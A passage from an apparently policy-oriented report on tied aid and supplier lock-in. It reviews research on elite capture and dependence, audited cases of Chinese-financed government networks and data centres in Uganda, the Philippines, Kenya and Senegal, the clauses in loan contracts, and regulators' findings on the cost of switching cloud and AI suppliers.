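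A later study led by Dreher and Fuchs came to the opposite conclusion, finding that living near a Chinese project reduced the probability that a person admitted paying a bribe to the police by 18.2 percentage points. Dreher and colleagues report both results in their survey but do not settle the disagreement. The results may differ partly because of which bribes each study counted, since a new project could bring better policing while officials who grant permits or allocate jobs ask for more bribes.

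These studies of home regions and bribes cover Chinese projects as a whole, so they can't isolate the effect of tying. China's projects differ from the World Bank's in sector, contractors, conditions and how freely the recipient government can choose the site. A president can also steer a road to his home town whether or not the aid is tied.

Aid can also affect politics when its supplier stays the same. The International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, sets an income threshold for eligibility, so researchers can study changes in access that happen for reasons other than politics. *The Double Edged of IDA Aid on Conflict and Governance* (2025), a brief from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, links this aid to fewer protests but more violent contests for power, and to weaker institutions in the early years. Rivals may fight harder for office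 because aid makes holding it more valuable.

Bourguignon and Gunning (2016), in *Foreign Aid and Governance*, describe one way this can happen as rent seeking, in which people work to obtain money instead of producing anything. They also warn that cause runs in both directions, because donors consider a country's institutions when they allocate aid. For example, a country may receive carefully restricted aid because it was already corrupt.

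### Is aid in kind harder to steal?

Amegashie and colleagues assume in their model that officials can steal untied aid but not tied aid. Their data show how donors respond to governance, but not whether tying aid reduces theft.

Fungibility weakens that assumption, because officials can still steal the money that a donated clinic saves the health ministry. Kaya (2009), a doctoral dissertation covering 67 countries from 1972 to 2000, estimated that almost 70% of aid was fungible and that each dollar of investment aid replaced about 90 cents of government investment. If these figures are right, a donor that delivers a $10 million clinic frees up about $9 million that the government would otherwise have invested. These averages depend on guesses about what governments would have spent without the aid, and a country too poor to have planned any clinics has no clinic money to shift.

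Some goods are easy to steal even when aid is tied. American food aid, supplied from American farms, is among the most tightly tied forms of aid. Nunn and Qian found that a 10% increase in this aid raised the incidence of civil conflict by 0.7 percentage points, and thought it likely that armed groups were seizing food in transit. Christian and Barrett have since pointed to several problems with the method, so the finding is suggestive at best.

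The Chinese projects also offer a rough test of whether bypassing the recipient's treasury prevents corruption, since China often pays its own contractors directly. If it did, bribery near the sites should not have risen, but two of the three research teams found that it had. The offshore deposits and the local bribes may be different kinds of corruption. Direct payment could stop a minister from skimming aid money without stopping an official from taking bribes for building permits.

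*A Conflict of Interests* (Aderonmu, 2018) lists the safeguards that critics of tying prefer, such as monitoring, published accounts and help for recipients to run their own projects. None of these studies directly compares those safeguards with tying. Without that comparison, the claim that tied aid is harder to steal is plausible for money that would otherwise pass through a ministry's bank account, but unproven for other aid.

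### Buying from the donor afterwards

Researchers who study dependence usually begin with trade. They use a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and check whether aid raises trade above that prediction. In *Does aid promote donor exports?*, Parra and Klasen applied this model to several donors between 1988 and 2007 and, unusually, separated tied from untied aid. They found that aid raised the donor's exports to the recipient on average. In the published version, by Martínez-Zarzoso and co-authors, 1% more aid went with 0.04% more exports, and the effect depended on how much of the aid donors had tied.

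If a 10% increase in aid raises exports by 0.4%, the added exports can be worth most of the added aid. For a donor that gives a country $100 million a year and sells it $2 billion of goods, $10 million more in aid would raise exports by $8 million. Two studies cited by Dreher and colleagues found returns of 83 cents and of up to $1.50 in German exports for each dollar of German aid. The machinery, electrical equipment and transport sectors gained most.

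Most of the $1.50 need not reflect dependence, because a dollar of tied aid spent on German pumps is itself a dollar of German exports. If Germany had tied all its aid, only the remaining 50 cents would suggest extra buying, perhaps of spare parts. The study behind the larger estimate, which covers 1962 to 2005, also found that aid from other EU members significantly reduced German exports to the same countries, so at least some buyers went elsewhere when another donor offered money.

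The effect of aid on exports also shrank over time in the study of several donors, and it was no longer statistically significant in 2000–07. Dreher and colleagues take this as a sign that donors were keeping their promise to untie aid. If so, the extra exports came from tying and largely stopped when tying ended. But a regression like this mostly measures whether exports rise when aid rises, so a ministry that became attached to one brand of generator in the 1980s and has bought the same number every year since would barely affect the result.

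Even a clear increase in later imports could have several explanations. Suppose a health ministry receives 50 ultrasound machines as tied aid and then buys five more from the same manufacturer every year for a decade. The doctors may like the machines, or the ministry may know of a rival that is 20% cheaper but be unable to afford new training and a new stock of parts. Customs records would look the same in both cases. The ministry may also have been a customer before the aid arrived, since donors give more to their trading partners.

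A researcher could separate these explanations by checking whether the ministry switches when the manufacturer raises its price well above the rival's. A satisfied customer would leave, while a locked-in customer would pay. The researcher could also check whether the manufacturer charges the ministry more than it charges new customers for the same machine, and whether ministries that have invested little in training switch more often. These tests require contracts and tender records, which national trade statistics don't contain.

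Dependence on money is easier to detect. Nielsen and co-authors found that armed conflict becomes significantly more likely when Western donors suddenly withdraw aid. Strange and co-authors found that this risk is lower where Chinese funding is available. This is some evidence that having a second source of help makes a country less exposed to the first donor's decisions, though governments that can attract two donors may be more stable to begin with.

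Aid can also weaken a government's ability to manage without it. Knack and Rahman found that a country's bureaucracy gets worse when many donors run separate programs, because the donors hire away its best staff. Gehring and co-authors found this harm only in countries with too little administrative capacity, and not consistently across sectors. But aid designed to help countries trade seems to raise their exports. One estimate is that each extra dollar raises the recipient's own exports by up to $3.66, mostly in countries that export little, while aid as a whole has no effect on exports.

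### How far the statistics support each charge

For aid in general, elite capture has the best statistical support of the charges examined here. Several studies that carefully address selection have found it in offshore bank deposits and in the location of projects. But none of them compares tied with untied aid, so they give no reason to think that tying makes capture worse, and the offshore results could even be an argument for tying.

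The claim that tying slows growth has the next-strongest support. It is the only one of the three for which researchers have repeatedly compared tied and untied aid, and they mostly find that tied aid does worse. Selection alone could produce that result, however, and the price studies are a much firmer reason to prefer untied aid. The claim that tying creates lasting dependence on the donor's suppliers has the weakest support. Aid did raise donors' exports, but the effect faded, and the trade figures don't show whether recipients kept buying by choice or because they were locked in.

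Very little of the growth research applies to AI packages from companies. If a provider gives $10 million in credits to a country with a GDP of $50 billion, the credits equal 0.02% of GDP, and their effect would be too small for a cross-country regression to detect. The trade results don't transfer well either, because they mostly concern physical goods. A ministry that builds its records system around one company's software may find it harder to switch suppliers than one that bought a German pump.

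The research on capture is more useful, provided the help takes a similar form. The offshore finding matters mainly for packages that include cash, such as a national startup fund or a contract to build a data centre. Unlike a subscription scheme such as Malta's, a data centre also needs land, permits and local workers, which create opportunities for the kind of bribery reported near Chinese construction sites.

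The home-region result is the most likely to carry over, because it depends on who chooses the beneficiaries. If a company lets a government decide which startups receive its credits or which province gets the first training centre, the government may well favour the president's home town. Researchers could test this cheaply by matching a published list of recipients against company ownership registers and politicians' birthplaces, and comparing the recipients with rejected applicants.

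## Government networks and data centres bought with tied loans

Audits, parliamentary inquiries and court records sometimes show how a particular ministry came to overpay for a system, which cross-country statistics can't. Several of them cover purchases that resemble a full-stack AI package, with a government borrowing from a foreign state bank to buy a digital system from a company based in the bank's home country. The best-documented cases involve loans from China Eximbank and equipment from Huawei or ZTE, so they are also the closest precedents for a Chinese AI package sold with its own financing.

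These cases are skewed towards failures. Auditors investigated Uganda's network because people had complained about its price and quality. A network that opened on time at a reasonable price would have attracted no forensic audit and little press coverage. The cases therefore show how a tied purchase can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Uganda's fibre backbone

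In 2006 Uganda borrowed $106 million from China Eximbank to lay a national fibre-optic network and connect government offices to it. Huawei won the contract that June without competition. The Chinese government had recommended the company, according to a news report reposted on the blog STI Africa (*Uganda*, 2012). In Daily Monitor's *Museveni stops Shs300b inflated telecom project*, former technology minister Aggrey Awori gave another reason, that officials thought they had no time for a tender because Uganda was about to host the 2007 Commonwealth summit.

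The government also signed without reviewing Huawei's bills of quantities, the itemised lists of materials and prices. A ministry task force could have compared the prices with market rates but did not, according to the Daily Monitor's *Government loses Shs107.8b in inflated Internet deal*.

Auditor General John Muwanga, who hired the consultancy Ernst & Young to examine the project, reported in 2013 that Uganda had lost, or could have saved, about $41.9 million on the first two phases. He called the price "grossly inflated". The government had paid much more per kilometre of fibre than many local telecom operators, some of which had also hired Huawei. This suggests that Huawei charged less to customers who could choose another supplier, though the cost per kilometre also depends on the terrain and the cable.

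An overcharge of this size would have cancelled most of the loan's benefit to Uganda. Computerwoche's *Uganda backbone project latest victim of corruption charges* reported that Uganda was to pay 2% interest over 20 years, with no repayments of principal for the first five. If Uganda then repaid in equal yearly instalments, the grant element (the share of the loan that is effectively a gift) would be about 51% under the DAC's current formula for the poorest countries, and the repayments would have been worth about $52 million when Uganda borrowed. If the auditor's whole $41.9 million was waste, Uganda got a network worth $64 million, and the gift falls to about 11% of the loan.

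On the same assumption, the tying cost would be 65%, far above the usual 15–30%. But the tie did not cause all of it. The auditor's total appears to include unnecessary equipment, some of it unused years later, and a ministry can over-order from any supplier. Officials could also have invited other Chinese companies to bid, which might have lowered the price while satisfying the lender. Bhagwati made this distinction in the 1960s, separating the unavoidable cost of a tie from the cost of buying badly within it.

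Forensic auditors also objected to the type of cable, G652, and said the network needed G655. The government's anti-corruption inspectorate had earlier reported that Huawei was laying cables with 24 fibre cores when experts recommended at least 96, according to Daily Monitor's *Forensics dispute quality of Uganda's internet cables*. The low core count is probably the more serious problem, because carriers around the world use G652, while a cable with too few cores limits how much capacity the government can add or lease out. Daily Monitor's *Government Internet plan runs into trouble* reported that the audit of the first phase also questioned $2.2 million reportedly spent on repairing broken installations.

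Godfrey Kibuuka, the ministry's director of communications, defended the deal before parliament's Public Accounts Committee. He said that Huawei's prices were fair and that the procurement regulator had approved everything because the project was partly for the summit. The committee blamed corruption and negligence, and its chairman spoke of fraud. The reported audit findings support the charge of negligence much better than those of corruption and fraud, because they show that officials failed to check prices. They do not trace money to anyone, so elite capture remains an allegation in this case.

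The audit had little lasting effect. Muwanga sent his findings to President Yoweri Museveni in June 2013, but Museveni said he did not see them until December 2014, when he told his prime minister to stop a further $9 million loan for Huawei's work. He later approved the loan during a visit to China, according to Techjaja's *President signs off $9 million loan for National Fiber project*.

Uganda got a network, which was originally planned to cover about 2,100 kilometres and 20 major towns. The finance ministry considered the first two phases substantially complete by the time of its briefing paper *Implementation in crisis*. The paper recommended a campaign to tell users which services the network offered, so some of the capacity was probably idle. The project was also slow, even without a tender. It was due to finish in March 2010, but only the first phase was complete by the middle of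 2013.

The evidence of dependence is mixed. In 2021 Museveni directed that Huawei, the Chinese firm that had built the first four phases, also build the fifth with 1.05 billion yuan from China Eximbank, according to The Capital Times (2024), a small local outlet. But Huawei does not control the network's daily operation. A private company, Soliton Telmec, managed it, and in April 2025 the government announced plans to hand it to the telecom company UTel, in which an investor from the United Arab Emirates would hold 60%, according to Parliament of Uganda's *UTel to take on operationalisation of National Backbone Infrastructure* (2025). Because Uganda can change operators without asking Huawei, it is less locked in than a government that rents the whole service.

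### The same network with World Bank money

A later extension of Uganda's network allows a rough comparison, because its lender, the World Bank, does not tie its loans. The bank lent $200 million for more fibre and a new hub through which most government data would pass. Critics still claimed that the terms of reference, which set out what bidders must supply, had been skewed in Huawei's favour, according to the Daily Monitor's *Row erupts over Shs800b internet project*.

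The dispute was partly about compatibility. The American company Juniper had designed the first such hub, and some insiders thought it unwise to let Huawei build the next one. Daily Monitor's *Police probe NITA over Shs700b internet project* reported that several technical officers lost their places on the project, purchases of key components stopped, and the police investigated. The claims about the terms of reference are unproven. Even if they are false, Juniper's role shows that a rival can supply an important part of a network that Huawei built, and the halt in purchasing shows that an untied loan doesn't prevent the delays and suspicions that people associate with tied ones.

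### The Philippines' cancelled broadband contract

The Philippine government never built the network it ordered from ZTE, so the record mostly covers how it chose the supplier. In September 2006 ZTE proposed a national broadband network linking government offices. The Chinese government would lend the money, and the loan could pay only for ZTE's contract. A month later a Philippine company, Amsterdam Holdings, presented a rival plan in which private investors would build and run the network, then hand it to the state. The economic planning agency began studying both proposals in February 2007, and the government signed a $329 million contract with ZTE on April 21, according to the Supreme Court of the Philippines (2021).

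The two plans were hard to compare on price. ZTE's plan would have left the government with a debt and a network. Under the other plan, investors would have paid at first and recovered the cost from users, including the government. A tender for one agreed design would have let officials compare prices directly.

Prosecutors alleged that Benjamin Abalos, then chairman of the election commission, brokered the deal in return for a commission. They accused him of offering 200 million pesos to Romulo Neri, the head of the planning agency, and $10 million to Jose de Venecia III, the majority shareholder of Amsterdam Holdings, to withdraw his bid. De Venecia testified that he had seen ZTE's list of materials and told Abalos the costs were inflated. Abalos denied offering bribes and said he had met ZTE's officials about a farming project.

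De Venecia was an interested witness because he wanted the contract himself. His father was Speaker of the House of Representatives, so politically connected people were involved in both competing plans, and the government might have faced questions about favouritism whichever it chose.

None of the main corruption cases ended in a conviction. The anti-graft court acquitted Abalos in 2016, finding that he had tried to arrange a partnership between the two rival companies but that prosecutors had not proved he brokered the government's contract for a fee. The Supreme Court let the acquittal stand in 2021, largely because it could not reweigh the evidence or try him twice. The Inquirer's *SC upholds Arroyo's acquittal in graft case over NBN-ZTE deal* (2021) reports that the court also upheld the acquittal of former president Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, and that prosecutors had not shown that the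 contract was grossly disadvantageous or that she sought personal gain. Rappler reported that Neri's graft case also failed, though an earlier proceeding had found him guilty of simple misconduct.

Critics alleged that the contract was overpriced by more than 50%, according to GMA News, but this is also unproven. If they were right, a fair price was below about $219 million and the government had agreed to pay at least $110 million too much. Nobody tested the claim with a new tender for the same design.

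The case offers better evidence of how a tied loan can make a bad contract harder to stop. Rappler reported that Arroyo learned of the alleged irregularities before the signing but went ahead because the deal involved another government. Cancelling a purchase that comes with a state loan may offend the lender's government as well as the vendor. Arroyo eventually cancelled the contract under public pressure, before the country could become dependent on ZTE, but the government had spent months on the project and got no network.

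### Kenya's data centre at Konza

Kenya is building Konza Technopolis, a new city about 60 kilometres from Nairobi. The technology ministry and Huawei came up with the idea for its data centre together. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan*, they signed a contract in June 2017, and China Eximbank agreed in April 2019 to lend 1.225 billion yuan, then about 17 billion Kenyan shillings, to pay for the data centre. The loan therefore did not impose Huawei on the ministry, but Huawei could expect Chinese state finance, and that prospect may have influenced the ministry's choice from the beginning.

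Kenya borrowed on generous terms, with 2% interest and until 2038 to repay. AidData, a research lab that tracks Chinese finance, calculates a grant element of 55.6%. At the DAC's 7% discount rate for lower-middle-income countries, it would be roughly 40%. Even then, Kenya would have gained from the loan unless Huawei's price was about two thirds or more above the best alternative. No published comparison shows what rivals would have charged.

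The Konza Technopolis Development Authority's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026), which includes the Auditor-General's findings for the year to June 2025, shows that, besides the data centre, the contract covered a backup site, smart-city systems such as traffic monitoring, network upgrades, 130 video-conference boards and 23,000 virtual desktops, which let staff work on a computer that runs in the data centre. By June 2025, three years after the project's planned end, the data centre was finished and the project as a whole was 92% complete.

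The virtual desktops are the clearest sign that Kenya bought more than it needed. The auditor had reported unused desktop infrastructure the previous year and found the problem still unresolved. A government that orders 2,000 desktops at a time can stop when demand runs out, but one that buys 23,000 in a single package has to find users for them all. A ministry that accepts AI licences for all its staff runs the same risk, although unused free licences cost it little.

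The data centre took on 96 government services that year, against a target of 60. But it earned 126.8 million shillings and spent 188.1 million on administration, a loss of 61.3 million before any loan payments. Interest on the full loan would be about 340 million shillings a year at the 2019 exchange rate, more than the data centre's entire income. This comparison is harsh, because the loan also paid for other systems and ministries may save money that does not appear in the data centre's accounts. The accounts may also understate its income, since the auditor found customers in the sign-up records who were missing from the revenue ledgers.

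Kenya's auditor has also criticised how the payments were made. The Chinese lender paid Huawei 4.4 billion shillings directly and could not produce documents to validate the payments, according to Mwanaspoti's *Audit flags Sh4.4bn Konza smart city job payment*. Defenders of tied aid argue that paying vendors directly protects the money from officials. At Konza, it also left the auditor unable to confirm what Kenya had bought with a loan it must repay.

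The record does not establish elite capture. However, John Tanui, the top civil servant for technology, was Huawei's deputy country chief executive before he ran the Konza authority for more than seven years. The audit makes no finding against him, and countries with few senior telecom engineers often hire them from the main supplier. But an official with that background should leave decisions about Huawei's next contract to someone else.

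A state body runs the data centre, which gives Kenya more freedom than a rented service would. Kenya could put other companies' servers in the same building and use the same power and cooling. Moving the software would be harder because the installation includes ROMA, a Huawei product that connects applications. If Kenya replaced ROMA, each service that relies on it would need new connections.

### Italian finance and a stalled Kenyan project

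Konza also shows that loans from countries other than China can be tied and have similar problems. Kenya borrowed from Italy too, and 9.2 billion shillings for the new city went to an Italian builder, Impresa Costruzioni Maltauro. Auditor-General Nancy Gathungu faulted the technology ministry for failing to provide proper documents for both the Italian and Chinese loans, and she received photocopies in support of the payments, according to The Standard's *ICT ministry in a spot over Sh12b foreign loans*. Her report also found problems with the city's roads, water and power, which the authority had bought under a single $391.9 million contract for construction and finance. The contractor handed over the work in May 2024, but a transit hub and a security entrance were still incomplete in November 2025.

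Projects without a foreign package can also go badly. Kenya's Treasury started a data recovery centre in Naivasha in 2009, under a 96-week contract worth 782 million shillings. The cost has reached 2 billion shillings, and the centre was still unfinished in the auditor's report for 2023–24, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Sh2 billion national data hub stalled for over a decade, report reveals*. Konza's data centre is late and loses money, but ministries are using it. The tied loan for Konza was the better choice if the realistic alternative was another project like Naivasha.

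### Senegal's data centre at Diamniadio

Senegal bought its government network in stages, and Huawei built each stage. Loans from China Eximbank funded almost all the company's contracts with the state, according to Georgetown University's *Chinese Huawei Group and the Building of Senegalese Digital Grammar*. One phase added 1,000 kilometres of fibre. The next was to add 2,565 kilometres, connect 300 administrative buildings and include a data centre in Diamniadio, a new town near Dakar, according to AidData.

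That data centre opened in 2021. It cost 46 billion CFA francs (about €70 million), and the state's own technology agency was to run it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *A new Government data center is being built in Senegal*. President Macky Sall ordered the government to move all state data there, including data hosted abroad. He presented the centre as a gain in digital sovereignty, the South China Morning Post reported. The claim is partly right, because a foreign hosting company can no longer cut off data that Senegal stores at home. But Senegal still needs parts, updates and repairs for equipment made by one foreign company.

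The published accounts of the centre date mostly from its opening, so they show what Sall ordered but not whether ministries complied. They contain no evidence of inflated prices or elite capture, but they can't rule out either, because nobody has published a forensic audit like Uganda's. The evidence best supports a charge of dependence, since Senegal went back to the same lender and supplier for each phase. But a satisfied customer would have done the same, and no public record shows what another company would have charged for the later phases.

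Senegal had another source of money. The African Development Bank, a multilateral lender that doesn't limit contracts to one country's companies, agreed to cover 87% of the €73.62 million cost of the Diamniadio technology park, according to eTrade for all's *Senegal*. Part of that money was to equip a data centre. It is unclear whether Huawei equipped the same facility, but the loan weakens any argument that only China would pay for digital infrastructure in Senegal. Still, the bank might not have paid for thousands of kilometres of fibre and a network for hundreds of government offices.

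### What the loan contracts contain

Few governments publish the loan agreements behind such projects. *How China Lends*, by Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, covers 100 public loan contracts in which Chinese state lenders committed $36.6 billion to borrowers in 24 countries between 2000 and 2020. It compares them with 142 contracts that Cameroon signed with 28 other lenders.

The study mainly covers debt terms, so it is a poor basis for counting how many loans restrict suppliers. It does describe one such clause in detail. In 2010 China Development Bank lent Ecuador $1 billion. Ecuador could spend 80% freely on several kinds of project but had to spend the other 20% on goods and services from selected Chinese contractors. A loan can also be tied without a clause about nationality, as with the Konza loan, which paid for a contract that already named Huawei.

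Secrecy clauses are much more common. Every China Eximbank contract in the sample signed after 2014 forbids the borrower to disclose its terms without the lender's consent, unless the law requires disclosure. Well under half of the comparison contracts have confidentiality clauses, and these mainly bind the lender, but two of the ten contracts from France's development agency have a clause similar to China Eximbank's. As with Malta's unpublished contract, secrecy makes overcharging harder to detect. Because of the legal exception, however, a country that passes a law requiring publication of its public debts can publish later contracts without breaching them.

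The default clauses can make it costly to leave a bad project. All the contracts from China Eximbank and China Development Bank let the lender demand full repayment if the borrower defaults on other debts. Commercial banks normally require the same right, but only 62% of the comparison loans from Western governments include it. Some China Development Bank loans also link unrelated projects. When a new government in Argentina tried to stop two dams on environmental grounds, the bank threatened to cancel a $2 billion railway loan, and the government quickly backed down.

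China Eximbank, not China Development Bank, financed the networks in Uganda, Kenya and Senegal, so the Argentine example does not apply to them directly. About 30% of the Chinese contracts also require the borrower to keep money in a special account that the lender can draw on, although this is less common in China Eximbank's contracts. A ministry that signs a technology contract financed this way should ask its treasury which other loans a dispute with the supplier could affect.

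The sample consists of whatever contracts were public and covers only about 5% of estimated Chinese lending from 2000 to 2017. But because each lender uses standard forms, the terms probably resemble those in unpublished loans. Gelpern and colleagues caution that they did not study enforcement systematically and that courts might not uphold some of the clauses.

Secrecy can produce false accusations as well as hide real problems. Kenya's auditor-general once wrongly described the Kenya Ports Authority as a borrower on Chinese railway loans, and a rumour spread that Kenya had pledged the port of Mombasa as collateral. According to The Conversation's *Kenya standard gauge railway contracts*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University traced the rumour to that mistake, and the released contracts confirmed that the Republic of Kenya was the borrower. An audit is therefore good evidence but not proof,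 and the overpricing figure for Uganda would be better supported if the government published the contract and the price lists behind it.

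## The cost of changing cloud and AI suppliers

Senegal went back to Huawei for each phase of its network, and no public record shows whether it was satisfied or could not afford to leave. Competition regulators can investigate this question better than auditors because they can order companies to hand over contracts, prices and customer data. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used this power to study cloud services, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it to study cloud companies' investments in AI developers. Both inquiries concern rich markets, but they cover Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make offers to governments elsewhere.

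### Leaving a cloud

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Summary of final decision* (2025). Across Britain and the European Economic Area, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each supplied 30–40% of basic cloud infrastructure, such as processing and storage. Google, the next largest, supplied 5–10%. Less than 1% of customers changed provider each year.

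Such a low switching rate could reflect satisfaction, since customers told the CMA that cloud providers offer quality and innovation, but many also thought that switching would cost more than it was worth. AWS and Microsoft have earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years, which is harder to do when customers can easily leave. The communications regulator, Ofcom, had already reported in its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* that providers compete mainly for customers moving to the cloud for the first time. The two-period model of lock-in predicts the same pattern, with bargains for new customers and weaker competition for existing ones.

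The most visible cost of leaving is the egress fee, which a cloud company charges customers for moving data out. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could not judge these fees from what customers had paid, because low spending might mean that the fees were low or that they were high enough to stop customers from leaving. The CMA's *Appendix M* instead calculates what British customers of AWS, Microsoft and Google would pay at list prices to move all their data out once. Spread over a typical three-year contract, the fees would average less than 5% of cloud spending each year. Customers who had to pay them all in one year would pay up to 5–10% of that year's spending. The smallest AWS and Microsoft customers would pay the most relative to their spending.

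This estimate is too high for customers with large discounts and too low for those who must copy data several times while running two clouds at once. Even so, a ministry that spends $2 million a year on cloud services would probably pay less than $200,000 in egress fees.

The work of changing cloud suppliers can be costly. Each company designs its own databases, access controls and other services, so a program written for one company's version won't run on another's without changes. DIGIT reported that IT teams in the CMA's customer research described incompatible data formats and databases that were hard to move. Switching also took staff away from their main work and lasted longer than they expected. Staff then have to learn the new supplier's tools.

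Suppose the ministry has 30 applications. Ten use only standard servers, and each takes an engineer two weeks to move. The other 20 rely on the provider's own database, and each takes three months. The move needs 65 months of work, which costs $390,000 at $6,000 a month. If the ministry had built all 30 on standard servers, the move would have cost $90,000. Much of the switching cost therefore depends on the tools the ministry's programmers choose, often years before anyone considers changing providers.

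### Discounts, credits and Microsoft's licences

Cloud companies also use discounts to keep customers. In a committed spend agreement, a customer promises to spend a set amount over several years in return for lower prices. The CMA found these agreements widespread but not harmful to competition in their current form, because rivals can profitably compete against them. A ministry can still lose money if it commits to more computing than it needs, as Kenya did with its 23,000 virtual desktops.

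The CMA took a similar view of cloud credits. Some companies complained that small providers cannot match the credits that Microsoft, AWS and Google offer. The CMA accepted that this could hurt small providers but found no harm to competition at present, though it said harm could appear if credits grew in value or changed in scope. This is good evidence against assuming that all credits harm competition. The finding may not apply to a country with only a few dozen startups, where one company's credits could pay for most of their computing and leave a local cloud company with few customers.

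The CMA did find harm from Microsoft's licensing. Many organisations can't or won't give up products such as Windows Server and the database program SQL Server, which they can run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or on a rival's. AWS and Google have to buy the software from Microsoft, sometimes at a higher price than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. If Microsoft charges Google £120 for a licence and sells the same software on Azure for £100, Google has to either lose £20 on each sale to match that price or charge more than Azure. Microsoft also withholds some products from its rivals, and customers usually cannot transfer licences they already own to AWS or Google.

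This resembles the bundling that Whinston analysed, where a firm's strength in one product weakens its competitors in another. It also affects what a government pays for AI. For a ministry that runs on Microsoft software, an AI package on Azure may look cheaper than one on Google's cloud, even if Google's computing costs less. Microsoft and AWS strongly disagreed with the CMA's findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*.

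To illustrate the possible harm, the CMA calculated that British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if cloud prices were 5% above the level in a well-functioning market. It did not measure the 5%, and it found that some cloud prices had risen in recent years while others had fallen. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) attributes a separate estimate of £60 million a year in costs to the public sector to the Open Cloud Coalition, which is an interested party because its members include Google.

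### Britain's changes in 2026

The CMA's investigators recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the board decided to accept voluntary steps from the two companies instead, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). British customers can now take their data out for free when they leave or move a single service, and they have at least 180 days to do it, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. Customers who permanently use two clouds pay no more than the provider's cost for moving data between them.

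Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* notes that these commitments are non-binding. However, the companies agreed to write the egress terms into their British customers' contracts, so those customers should be able to enforce them.

By October, AWS and Microsoft had linked their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still wants them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds. In November it began collecting evidence from developers on this and on Kubernetes, widely used software that can run applications on all the big clouds, according to *Business software and cloud services* (CMA, 2026).

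Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to tackle product bundles. The CMA's figures partly support them, since the fees were small for most customers and abolishing them removes only a small part of the cost of leaving. For a small agency with a lot of data and few applications, though, the waiver could determine whether it switches.

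The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences by March, and in May it opened an investigation into the company's business software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office, security tools and databases. It plans to look early at licensing to rival clouds and at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft disagrees and says its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others. The final decision is due by February 13, 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

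### Investments that return as cloud sales

The closest documented case of tied startup funding involves two of the largest AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes their deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet. FTC staff ordered documents from all five companies, but the amounts below come from public reporting that the staff collected.

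| Partnership | Investment | Cloud spending the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise linked to the latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in the company. In 2023, Anthropic also agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years.

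FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a company must spend part of an investment on the investor's own services. In a hypothetical case, a cloud company buys $10 million of shares in a startup, which must spend $8 million of the money on the investor's cloud. If those services cost the cloud company $5 million to provide, it has paid a net $7 million for $10 million of shares. One cloud company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another noted that it could resell the computing equipment, or use it internally, if the developer ran out of money. At least one company has said publicly that it negotiates investments and cloud contracts separately, but internal documents suggested to the staff that several companies saw the two as linked.

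The startup loses nothing from this condition if it would have bought the same services at the same price anyway. If a rival cloud would have done the work for $6 million instead of $8 million, the condition costs the startup $2 million, just as a binding tie raises costs for an aid recipient. The startup may still be better off overall because it gets the capital and, in some of these deals, discounted computing. In 2023, AI chips were so scarce that one cloud company admitted internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that couldn't commit to long contracts.

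Several of the deals also restricted developers' dealings with other cloud companies, and OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. The staff warned that such terms, combined with spending commitments, could turn AI developers into long-term customers. But OpenAI's exclusivity had ended by November 2025, when it announced a $38 billion contract with AWS. Google and Amazon, which compete in cloud services, had both invested in Anthropic by the end of 2023.

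Both developers had bargaining power because every large cloud company wanted their business. A ten-person startup in Kigali with a grant it must spend on one cloud would have much less. National startup funds that pay out credits or require spending with the sponsor would therefore probably tie their recipients to a supplier more tightly than these deals tied OpenAI.

The FTC staff's work is valuable because they could read contracts and internal messages that outsiders can't. However, they did not conduct a formal legal or economic analysis, accuse anyone of breaking the law or study ordinary startups. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the American law firm Troutman, describes the work's significance as uncertain under the Trump administration.

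### Software written for one kind of chip

AI developers can also become tied to a type of chip. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, so a developer that moves to another company's chips has to rewrite the programs that control them directly. Amazon's equivalent works only with Amazon's AI chips, which customers can use only through AWS. CUDA ties a developer to Nvidia but not to one cloud, since every large cloud company rents out Nvidia chips. A developer that builds on Amazon's chips would have to change its chips as well as its cloud to leave AWS.

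FTC staff offer one measure of how long changing cloud suppliers can take. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and 17 months later, in December 2020, a change to its public code carried the note "move to azure". This is weak evidence, because the note concerns the code for one older model and OpenAI may have finished most of the work earlier.

Chip software matters most to governments that train their own models. A ministry that sends requests to a model on a company's servers never deals with the chip software. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can usually use free software that supports several makers' chips, although it may lose some speed.

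### Models, prompts and agents

Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing a cloud provider. An application sends text to the model and receives text back, and many companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, as does the free software that runs open-weight models. A programmer can often switch an application to another model by changing a few lines of code.

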